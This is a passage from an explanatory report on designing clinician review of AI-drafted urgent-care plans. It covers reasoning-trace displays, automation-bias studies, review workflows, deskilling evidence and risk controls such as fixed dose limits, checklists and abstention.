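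The participants were lay people judging moral scenarios, so the percentages do not transfer to physicians, who would probably notice some medical omissions. But most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were also omissions, so showing a trace is a weak defence against the most serious errors.

### Right diagnoses, unsafe steps

A clinician who checks only the final diagnosis can also miss danger in the plan. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases in stages. At each stage, an AI system received only the information available then and recommended tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. An AI judge rated every decision, and clinicians rated a sample to correct the judge's results.

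In tests of AI models on 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 55.2% of the runs that reached an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76.2% for a set of American hospital admissions and 39.6% for a set of published cases. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision.

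The ratings measure potential harm, since no patient received this advice. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as harmful. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but omitted urgent actions are a clear enough danger to take into account when designing the screen. If the diagnosis is in large type and the plan is in small type, the clinician may approve both because the diagnosis looks right. The urgent actions should be at least as prominent as the diagnosis.

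### Comparing the displays

| Display | Main benefit | Main risk | Evidence on error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Often mentions a misleading statement that the response leaves out | Too long to read, and persuasive when wrong | Helped monitoring software; no trial with clinicians found |
| Summary of the trace | Quick to read | Can drop the one detail that matters | No trial with clinicians found |
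| Sources with the exact passage | The clinician can check the wording | A passage on the right topic can make a wrong answer look proven | CORA: higher accuracy, but weaker resistance to wrong advice that seemed supported |
| Findings for and against | Puts contrary facts in view | The model may leave out the decisive finding | None found |
| What would change the answer | Shows which finding to recheck | The model's prediction about itself may be wrong | None found |
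| Stated uncertainty | Draws attention to doubtful drafts | A wrong answer can look certain | Lay readers caught more errors in cautious wording; no trial with clinicians found |

Length alone makes showing the **full trace** a poor default. If a trace runs to 1,500 words and a clinician reads 250 words a minute, reading 1,000 traces a week would take 100 hours. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints from a survey of nine experienced users that traces were too long and that their conclusions were hard to connect to the evidence. The paper also presents a diagram that flags suspect steps, which 16 interviewees found helpful. None of this work involved clinicians. The team behind AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, chose to withhold traces from physicians altogether.

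**Summary.** A summary saves time but adds another chance for error, because a smaller model may write it. The product may also show only labels such as "analysing", which give the clinician nothing to check. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop offering users a model's own reasons because, in their view, text that resembles human thought makes people treat the system as an expert. They did not run an experiment, and their argument goes too far if it also discourages showing facts that a clinician can check. It is still a good reason not to present a summary as what the model "thought".

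Clinicians can check an exact passage from a source much more easily than a general reference to a guideline. The screen should still make clear what the passage can establish. For example, a guideline's description of the typical pain of a muscle strain doesn't show that this patient has one. Chanda and colleagues suggest marking whether a source proves the answer or only matches its topic, and warning the clinician when the search found little. They have not tested either idea.

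**Findings for and against.** Listing the findings for and against the model's conclusion might help with errors that a reasoning trace makes look reasonable, because the clinician sees the contrary facts without having to search for them. It will not help if the model selects the findings for both lists and overlooks the same fact in each. A safer version would add a checklist that clinicians wrote in advance for each main complaint, and ordinary software could mark which items are missing from the record.

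To show the clinician what would change the answer, the software can delete a finding, run the model again and display the result. It should not rely on the model's own prediction, since models often fail to respond to changed facts. If the answer stays the same, the other findings may have been enough to support it, which is also a limitation when researchers use this method to test faithfulness.

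**Stated uncertainty.** Park and colleagues found that participants reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with cautious wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording. But wording is easy to adjust, and a system that hedges every answer gives no useful warning. A measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated runs, is a better basis for the on-screen message.

The most defensible choice for the urgent-care clinic is to show the clinician a short set of facts they can check. The clinic should keep the full reasoning trace for monitoring software and error investigations, and clinicians could open it through a link.

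### A display for chest pain

In this invented case, a 52-year-old woman has had chest pain for two days. It gets worse when she twists or breathes deeply. She lifted heavy boxes at the weekend and took a nine-hour flight the week before. The model's draft ranks muscle strain first and recommends painkillers and rest at home.

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| **Before she goes home** | No heart tracing (ECG) recorded. No clot-risk assessment recorded. |
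| **Possible diagnoses** | 1. Muscle strain. 2. Clot in the lung. 3. Heart attack. |
| **Supports muscle strain** | "Worse when I twist" and "lifted boxes on Saturday" (patient's words, 10:42) |
| **Does not fit muscle strain** | Pulse 108 and oxygen 93% (nurse, 10:50) |
| **Not recorded** | Leg swelling, previous clots, hormone treatment |
| **Guidance** | "Assess the risk of a clot in any adult with chest pain and unexplained low oxygen." *General guidance: does not confirm a diagnosis.* |
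| **Repeated runs** | Muscle strain first in three of five runs, clot in the lung first in two. *The model's answer is unstable.* |
| **Altered runs** | Without the lifting: clot in the lung first. Without the pulse and oxygen readings: no change. |
| **Decision** | Approve, edit, or reject with a reason |

The missing actions come first because they are urgent and easy to overlook. They are taken from the clinicians' checklist, so they appear even if the model omits them. Each finding links to its place in the record, and the clinician can recheck the pulse and oxygen in under a minute.

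The altered runs are the most revealing part of the display because they suggest that the model relied heavily on the lifting and gave little weight to two abnormal readings. A fluent trace could have mentioned both readings even if they had little effect on the model's answer. This display takes seven runs per patient instead of one, so the clinic might reserve the extra runs for complaints such as chest pain, where a wrong answer could be fatal.

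Giving the clinician space to explain a rejection matters if the system will revise the draft. Chen, Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of responding to a system's first error. Telling the system only that its decision was unacceptable fixed the error in 24.8% of cases, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed it in 73.6%. But a new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. The clinician therefore has to check the whole revised plan, including the parts that were right the first time.

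## Setting up the clinician's review so that errors are caught

Checkable facts protect patients only if the clinician uses them to catch the model's mistakes. To measure how often clinicians do this, researchers have shown them advice known to be wrong. Clinicians often miss the errors, but how often depends on the task, the reviewer and how the review is set up, and a clinic can influence the last two.

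### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

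No AI was involved, the error rate was far higher than a real product's, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but not how often this happens in a screening programme.

Qazi and colleagues tested a setup closer to the urgent-care service. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3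 percentage points.

Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so some physicians may have avoided the errors because they never saw them. The trial shows that the course was not enough, but it cannot show whether the course helped because it had no untrained comparison group.

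In a trial reported by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI prediction and once without. The prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those 120 (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction.

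However, in 81 of the 93 wrong diagnoses, the same pathologist also got the case wrong without the AI. The other 12 were right without it. The published counts imply that pathologists were right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so using it lost them at least 12 of 39 correct diagnoses, or about three in ten. A few of these changes may be due to chance, because pathologists do not always give the same answer twice.

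The 81 shared errors are a different problem from automation bias, and more careful reading may not solve it. If the model and the reviewer find the same cases difficult, the reviewer will approve the model's errors in good faith. For these cases, a clinic needs another source of information, such as a further test, a specialist or a telephone call the next day.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) also measured how often physicians agree with wrong suggestions they have not seen. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8%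 for physicians who could not. Without the second group, the whole 55.8% would have looked like automation bias. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

These studies mostly concern wrong suggestions. The best evidence on missing suggestions is an eye-tracking study, reviewed by Sánchez, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The study was small and had an artificially high share of AI errors, but it suggests that an output showing no problem can make a reviewer search less thoroughly. This is relevant to a service whose most likely serious error is an omission.

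Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A second clinician who reads the first one's AI-influenced note is therefore not checking the case independently.

### What clinicians gain

A review process that discouraged clinicians from using the AI at all would also leave some patients without a correct diagnosis. Across all cases in the pathology trial, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI, and the median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds. In the Spanish simulation, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% of those without it.

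The gain can be larger when physicians lack specialist knowledge. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomised 84 physicians to diagnose five cases using internet search, either alone or with the reasoning model RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.44 percentage points.

Access to a good model doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a later trial in which physicians with a chatbot made safer decisions about patient care than colleagues without one, but spent more time on each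 case.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies from clinical settings and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the team rarely achieves full complementarity. A Hindustan Times article, apparently about the same analysis, reports that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

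The pathology trial helps explain how a team can do worse than its AI. The AI's predictions were right in 97.7% of assisted readings, but the pathologists' final diagnoses were right in only 91.7%. The pathologists must therefore have reached a wrong diagnosis despite a correct prediction about 350 times, nearly four times as often as they agreed with an incorrect prediction. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice as well as rejecting incorrect advice, and these pathologists lost more accuracy by failing to accept correct advice.

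Medical Economics reports an argument, based on such results, that adding a human to check the AI's work makes the outcome worse when the AI is better than the human. One proposed cause is "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. This is a serious objection to asking clinicians to second-guess every answer, but a much weaker reason to remove them from urgent care. The experiments mostly use tidy cases with a known answer, and a model that outperforms clinicians on those may still miss something that only an examination would reveal.

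Some of the poor teamwork may also come from how the experiments were designed. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review and argues that their designs paid too little attention to whether people could learn when to trust the AI. Clinicians in routine practice also have difficulty learning this if they never find out what happened to their patients. The urgent-care clinic could send each clinician a monthly list of their patients who returned or went to hospital, with the original draft and the clinician's changes.

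### Judgement before or after the draft

Clinicians can record their own judgement before they see the AI's draft, which is one way to preserve independent thinking. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which people deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first. The effect appeared among both physicians and lay people, and was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

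Liu and colleagues' analysis seems to conflict with this finding, since teams gained more when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. Both findings can be true, because if the AI is usually right, deferring to it more raises average accuracy but also lets more of its errors through. Liu and colleagues also compared different studies, so differences in the tasks may explain part of their result.

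A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues had the AI give either the first opinion or the second. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and that clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The clinic can therefore ask for the clinician's judgement first and still benefit from the AI.

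Another reason to keep the two judgements separate is that a clinician who has already read the AI's draft may repeat its errors, which would make combining the judgements much less useful. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combined human and AI judgements did best in a study of written cases because people and AI systems made different errors.

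In the urgent-care clinic, the clinician could examine the patient, then type the most likely diagnosis and the most dangerous one to exclude. The draft would appear only after that, with any disagreement highlighted. For the woman with chest pain after a long flight, a clinician might type "muscle strain" and "clot in the lung". The first entry agrees with the draft, but the second makes it obvious that the plan includes no assessment for a clot. The main advantage over a yes-or-no question is that the clinician has an independent list to check the draft for omissions.

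At 20 seconds a patient, the entries would take about five and a half hours a week. The clinic could save most of that time by asking for them only for complaints such as chest pain, severe headache and breathlessness. The method could also backfire if clinicians became attached to their first idea. Goh and colleagues suggested this as one reason physicians using GPT-4 did so much worse than GPT-4 alone, but they did not test it.

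### Every draft or selected drafts

Clinicians who review everything to the same depth have less attention for each item. The best evidence that a service can safely reduce human reading comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez summarises. AI-supported reading cut the reading workload by 44.2% compared with the standard two readers, and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. But reading a mammogram means answering one narrow question about an image, whereas an urgent-care draft can be wrong in dozens of ways.

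Guo and colleagues proposed using their model's confidence to decide which cases need a second pathologist. On 250 biopsies and 271 frozen sections (tissue examined during an operation), skipping the second review for the most confident predictions of cancer would have removed it for 68.8% and 83.0% of cases respectively. All of the selected biopsies and 99.1% of the selected frozen sections were malignant. Although the researchers fixed the required accuracy in advance, they chose the confidence cut-offs using the same patients, so these figures are probably optimistic. Under the proposal, a first pathologist would still review every case.

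Disagreement between repeated runs of a language model is a reasonable way to select drafts for closer review, but clinicians should also closely review a random sample of the drafts on which the runs agreed. Otherwise, the clinic would not know what the selection was missing.

The urgent-care service still needs a clinician to approve every draft, but it can choose how much time each one gets.

### Live or delayed review

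A clinician can review the AI's work during the consultation or after it. Live review lets the clinician ask another question or examine the patient again, but it divides the clinician's attention between listening, thinking and reading. In the Spanish simulation, where suggestions appeared during the conversation, consultations took 10.7% longer.

Delayed review separates the interview from the decision. Google's researchers designed a physician-centred version of the chatbot AMIE that interviews patients without giving them individual medical advice. A physician later reviews and edits its proposed assessment before the patient receives it. The physician can work without interruption and group similar cases, and a specialist in another building can do the review.

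Delayed review is suitable only when the patient can safely wait, which rules it out for a possible stroke or heart attack. The reviewing physician must also notice any relevant question the chatbot failed to ask, such as one about recent travel, and contact the patient again. In urgent care, delayed review would suit repeat prescriptions and minor rashes, as long as the physician can call the patient and the clinic tells patients what to do if they get worse while waiting.

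A physician can also watch live while an AI interviews a patient, and step in if needed, as in a clinic study of AMIE. This lets the physician reach the patient immediately but saves no physician time.

### The reviewer's expertise, time and authority

Less experienced reviewers are usually easier to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as normal without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as normal both times.

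*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 21 clinicians. When the AI was wrong, trainees never reached the right decision, and fully trained clinicians did so 66.67% of the time. These percentages imply only ten decisions with wrong advice, four of them by trainees, so the exact numbers mean little. Clinicians' confidence was high whether the AI was right or wrong, which is more worrying.

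A clinic should avoid making its most junior staff the only check on the model, because they may accept bad advice. Reviewers should also be able to hand a draft outside their specialty to someone else, such as when a surgeon is asked to review one about a rash. The clinic should watch for very experienced reviewers dismissing good advice.

Training helps reviewers understand the system, but Qazi and colleagues' results suggest that it should not be the main safeguard. A warning at the moment of decision may do more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, as judged by three other language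 models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than a mistake that all of them would make. A green light on a shared mistake could make the clinician even less likely to question it.

Reviewers need enough time to check the draft, but time alone does not ensure that they catch errors. In Qazi and colleagues' study, physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Linking each claim to the relevant line in the record may therefore prevent more errors than an extra minute of reading.

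**Access to the patient.** Participants in most of the experiments saw only images or written cases. The urgent-care clinician can examine the patient, for example by rechecking a low oxygen reading or pressing on a painful muscle. This should help catch errors, although none of these experiments measured how much. The benefit disappears if the clinic assigns approval to someone who sees only the draft, or if the clinician reads the draft first and examines only what it mentions.

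Rejecting a draft should take no more effort than approving it. The chest-pain display described earlier prompts for a reason only when the clinician rejects the draft, which helps correct the draft but makes approval easier at the end of a long shift. The clinic could let clinicians select common reasons with one click, and could also require a reason for approval in high-risk cases. According to Sánchez, the ethicist Daniel Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected AI advice, and that they give a reason other than that the AI gave it. For example, a doctor could write "no clot risk factors, normal oxygen" rather than "agree with draft".

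If managers expect 20 approvals an hour and question anyone who falls behind, clinicians will reject fewer of the AI's drafts, whatever their job descriptions allow.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians may become less able to catch errors as they use AI. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months afterwards. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

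The difference of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but Sánchez points out that the study was not randomised and that a change in the patients, the season or a longer trend could have produced the fall. For example, if the centres began to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. The study was also too short to show whether the loss would last. The result is an early warning from one task and does not prove that AI makes doctors less skilled in general.

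Even if the loss is real, it must be weighed against the gain in detection while the AI is in use. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients at a centre that uses AI for every colonoscopy might therefore benefit overall, while a centre that uses it only on some days could harm patients seen on the days without it.

The concern is broader for a reasoning model because the clinician who forgets how to work up chest pain is also responsible for noticing a bad plan for it. Trainees may never learn how. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* calls this "never-skilling" and cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

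The urgent-care clinic could turn off the AI drafts for one session in ten and compare the clinicians' decisions with those from earlier unassisted sessions. These sessions would also keep staff practised for days when the system is down. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unassisted performance but notes that nobody yet knows how often to run them or how large a change they could detect. Trainees could write their own assessment of every patient before opening the draft.

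### What the review catches and what it costs

Suppose that 50 of the urgent-care service's 1,000 weekly drafts are seriously wrong. If clinicians catch 65% of them, about 18 get through, compared with about 33 if they catch 35%. The difference is 15 patients a week, or 780 a year. In both cases the model is the same, and review takes 50 hours a week at three minutes per draft.

Both rates are close to those in the CORA experiment, where physicians who had the right answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer about 65% of the time overall and 35% of the time when a citation seemed to support the advice. Clinicians who start without the right answer would probably do worse.

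The clinic could spend the same 50 hours differently. Suppose software flags 200 drafts as doubtful, and clinicians spend seven minutes on each of those and two on each of the other 800. Assume they catch 80% of the errors in the flagged drafts and 35% in the rest.

| Use of the 50 hours | Serious errors that get through each week |
|---|---|
| Three minutes each, 65% caught | About 18 |
| Three minutes each, 35% caught | About 33 |
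| Selective review, with 40 of the 50 errors in flagged drafts | About 15 |
| Selective review, with 25 of the 50 errors in flagged drafts | About 21 |

On these assumptions, selective review catches more errors than an even review that detects 65% of them only if the flagged fifth of the drafts contains at least 34 of the 50 errors. The clinic should therefore measure how many errors are in the flagged drafts before cutting review time for the other drafts.

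A second reviewer for every draft would bring the total to 100 hours. If the second reviewer caught 65% of the errors the first one missed, about six would get through. The true number would almost certainly be higher, because the errors the first clinician misses tend to be the difficult ones, as the 81 shared errors in the pathology trial suggest.

The calculation also has to include the 950 sound drafts. The pathologists went wrong despite a correct prediction roughly 7% of the time. If clinicians made 7% of the sound drafts worse, about 66 patients a week would receive a poorer plan than the model had proposed. Most of those changes might be minor, but a clinic that counts only the errors caught will overestimate the value of its review.

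Finally, a clinician who spends three minutes on each draft reviews 20 an hour, of which one, on average, is seriously wrong. In the experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues, between 30% and 50% of the advice in the test cases was wrong. Errors are much rarer in practice, which makes it harder to stay alert for them.

### Signs that the review has become nominal

A clinician who has stopped checking still produces a signature for every patient, so the clinic has to look for other evidence.

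A very low override rate, meaning that clinicians reject or substantially change few drafts, can reflect an accurate model or careless approval. Sánchez adds that the cases may be simple or that the software may give clinicians no real chance to disagree. An independent audit can help separate these explanations. If auditors find 5% of drafts are seriously wrong and clinicians override only 0.5%, the review is catching at most one serious error in ten. A high override rate is not necessarily reassuring either, because tired or distrustful clinicians may be rejecting good advice.

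A very short viewing time can show that a clinician signed a draft without reading all of it. Ten seconds is too short for a 200-word draft, which takes 48 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Some short views are harmless, such as when the clinician has already written the same plan, and a long view may only mean that the screen stayed open during a telephone call. The clinic should therefore look for patterns, such as viewing times that halve in the last two hours of a shift or hardly differ between a sore throat and chest pain. Software can also record whether the clinician opened the patient's results.

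The most direct test of the clinician's review is to insert a known error into an occasional AI draft and see whether the clinician catches it. The software must block any resulting order and reveal the error as soon as the clinician signs, while the patient is still in the room. Staff should know in advance that the clinic does this. The planted errors should include omissions, because planting only obviously wrong drugs would make the review look better than it is.

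A detection rate based on only a few planted errors is imprecise. If clinicians catch 13 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. If they catch 65 of 100, the range narrows to between 55% and 74%. At two planted errors a week, the clinic would need almost a year to collect 100, so it should combine results across clinicians and avoid ranking individuals on a few cases. A run of misses on the same kind of error is still worth acting on at once, for example by adding the missing item to the checklist above the draft.

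## Limiting the harm when the system is wrong or stops working

Even careful reviewers miss some errors, so a clinic needs other controls to keep a wrong draft from injuring a patient. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. Clinics should start choosing controls by looking at the errors that language models actually make.

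### Most severe errors are omissions

The best evidence comes from NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Over 80% of the severe errors it found in AI advice were omissions. Its 1,100 tasks consist of 100 cases and ten altered versions of each. Three physicians rated each possible action, which gave 12,747 ratings. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

Even a perfect filter for dangerous recommendations would therefore remove less than a fifth of the severe errors. If 40 of the 50 serious errors assumed earlier in the urgent-care service's weekly drafts were omissions, the filter would leave all 40 in place.

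The benchmark probably overstates omissions somewhat. The grading software often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it, and many of the missing actions were counselling or follow-up, which a generalist physician might also leave out. The cases were selected, and the results do not estimate how often patients come to harm. But Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in hospital admissions, where physicians most often criticized the AI for omitting a time-critical action (42.0%), compared with 15.0% for settling on a diagnosis too early.

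Doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than any system tested, so withholding a bad draft is safe only if someone else quickly works out what the patient needs.

Clinicians can also leave out good advice from the model. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians often omitted appropriate suggestions from GPT-5.4 and still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. A plan that combined the physician's own ideas with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions would have outscored both.

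The scoring ignored cost, so this is not a reason to adopt every suggestion. But it does support a simple control at sign-off. The urgent-care screen could list each suggested action missing from the clinician's final plan, with buttons to add or decline it.

### The order of controls

Device engineers rank risk controls by how little they depend on people acting correctly. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* gives an order much like that in Article 9 of the AI Act. Safe design comes first, such as a syringe that cannot be used twice, followed by protective measures such as covers and alarms, and then warnings and training. The MDR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), legally requires manufacturers to follow this order. They must also verify that each control works and check that it adds no new risks.

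Providers of reasoning models have little official help in applying the order. In June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published guidance on machine-learning risks in medical devices, but it excluded large language models and generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) criticises the exclusion as hard to apply, because language models meet the guidance's definition of machine learning. Providers can still use the guidance's table of hazards, which includes overtrust.

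### Narrow scope and fixed limits

The most reliable design control is to leave out any ability the system does not need. If the urgent-care model has no connection to the ordering system, it cannot order a drug, whatever it writes. Ordinary software can also check a patient's date of birth and send every child to a clinician before the model runs. This is safer than instructing the model not to assess children, because the model might not follow the instruction.

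Limiting the system to certain kinds of cases does not protect patients when the software cannot recognise a case outside those limits, such as that of a stroke patient who types only "dizzy". If the system turns away half of the patients, busy clinicians may also move the risk elsewhere by pasting those cases into a general chatbot that has none of the clinic's controls.

Fixed limits restrict how large an error can be. For example, software could reject any dose above a maximum that clinicians have set. The limit has to be kept outside the model, so that a persuasive argument in the model's draft cannot change it.

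### UpDoc's fixed protocol

With UpDoc, an insulin-dosing product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, patients with type 2 diabetes report their blood sugar, meals, doses and symptoms by typing or speaking. Before they start, a clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the method for adjusting the dose. According to the FDA's clearance summary (2025), the software bases its instructions solely on this protocol.

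The summary also describes these safeguards:

- By default, one adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20%, unless the clinician sets a different limit.
- Increases come at least three to ten days apart, depending on the insulin and the clinician's choice. Decreases can be daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review.
- If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

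Neither the summary nor the FDA's separate decision summary mentions a language model, but the law firm McGuireWoods reports that the company describes UpDoc as using patient-facing language models. Innolitics describes the cleared product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

This arrangement stops a language model from inventing a dose, but the protocol can still calculate a dose from a wrong input. Suppose the patient reports a glucose reading of 150 and the software records 250. For someone who takes 30 units, the 20% limit allows at most six extra units at the next adjustment. But four 20% increases in a row would raise the dose to about 62 units, so the clinician's maximum dose matters as much as the limit on each step. UpDoc can take readings directly from a glucose meter, which avoids mishearing a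 number. The meter would not help if a symptom was missed in the conversation, because the lock would not activate.

The evidence for UpDoc's safety is mostly technical. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software checks and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The company did no clinical testing for the clearance. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier trial of a voice assistant for the same task. Its users reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial had only 32 participants, so it would most likely have missed a serious dosing error that affects one patient in 100.

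UpDoc's limits can also change without a new FDA application. Under a plan the FDA approved in advance, the company may raise the highest dose clinicians can configure or redefine the symptoms the system recognises. Each change must pass predefined tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. A hospital should still read every change notice, because a looser limit could affect a patient more than a new screen would.

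The urgent-care provider could copy this design for antibiotics by having ordinary software take the dose from a table that clinicians have approved. The design would not work for diagnosis, because no formula can reliably identify the cause of a symptom such as chest pain.

### Checklists against omissions

The most direct protection against omissions is to make checklists like the one in the chest-pain display compulsory, so that the clinician cannot sign until each item is present or marked unnecessary with a reason. Counselling and follow-up, which made up many of the omissions in NOHARM, suit this method because they vary little between patients.

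Suppose the clinic writes checklists for complaints that account for 25 of the 40 weekly omissions, and the lists catch 80% of those 25. Twenty omissions would remain each week, mostly for complaints without a list or for needs specific to one patient, such as a drug that requires a kidney test.

A checklist can fail if the software chooses the wrong one. If a patient having a heart attack types "indigestion", the software may choose a list that doesn't include a heart tracing. Clinicians are also more likely to tick items without doing them when the list is long. The clinic can reduce this by letting software tick an item only when it finds the result in the record.

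Asking the model for a more complete answer takes fewer resources but is less dependable. When Wu and colleagues added such an instruction, general-purpose models improved but specialised clinical tools got worse, so the clinic should test any such instruction on the product it uses.

### Checks by rules or a second model

Rule-based checks compare the plan with facts in the record. They can catch every penicillin order for a patient with a recorded allergy, unless the allergy appears only in a scanned letter. They do not check whether the diagnosis makes sense.

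A second language model can review the whole case, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Wu and colleagues found that models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they reviewed answers from another company's model instead of their own, probably because the models' errors overlapped less. The strength of the model that produced the final answer mattered more than whether the review was cross-company, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone. Having a weaker model edit a stronger model's drafts could therefore make them less safe.

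A second model may also raise too many alarms. When Chen and colleagues had an AI judge rate decisions for harm, it marked 50.0% as potentially unsafe, while physicians marked 23.5%. Agreement between the judge and the physicians was low (0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If a second model flagged half of the urgent-care drafts, clinicians would probably soon ignore it. It would be better to ask it narrow questions, such as whether the plan accounts for every abnormal result.

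### Abstention

Abstention means that the system withholds its answer and passes the case to a person. Each draft gets a confidence score *s*, such as the number of repeated runs that agree, and the system shows the draft only if *s* is at least a threshold *t*. Two quantities describe the result:

- the share of cases answered, *A(t)* = P(*s* ≥ *t*);
- the error rate among the answered cases, *R(t)* = P(wrong | *s* ≥ *t*).

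If the system shows a draft only when its score reaches a threshold *t*, then out of *N* cases it shows *N* × *A(t)* × *R(t)* wrong drafts on average, where *A(t)* is the share of cases answered and *R(t)* is the error rate among the drafts shown. Raising the threshold lowers the share answered, but it lowers the error rate only if wrong drafts tend to have lower scores than right ones.

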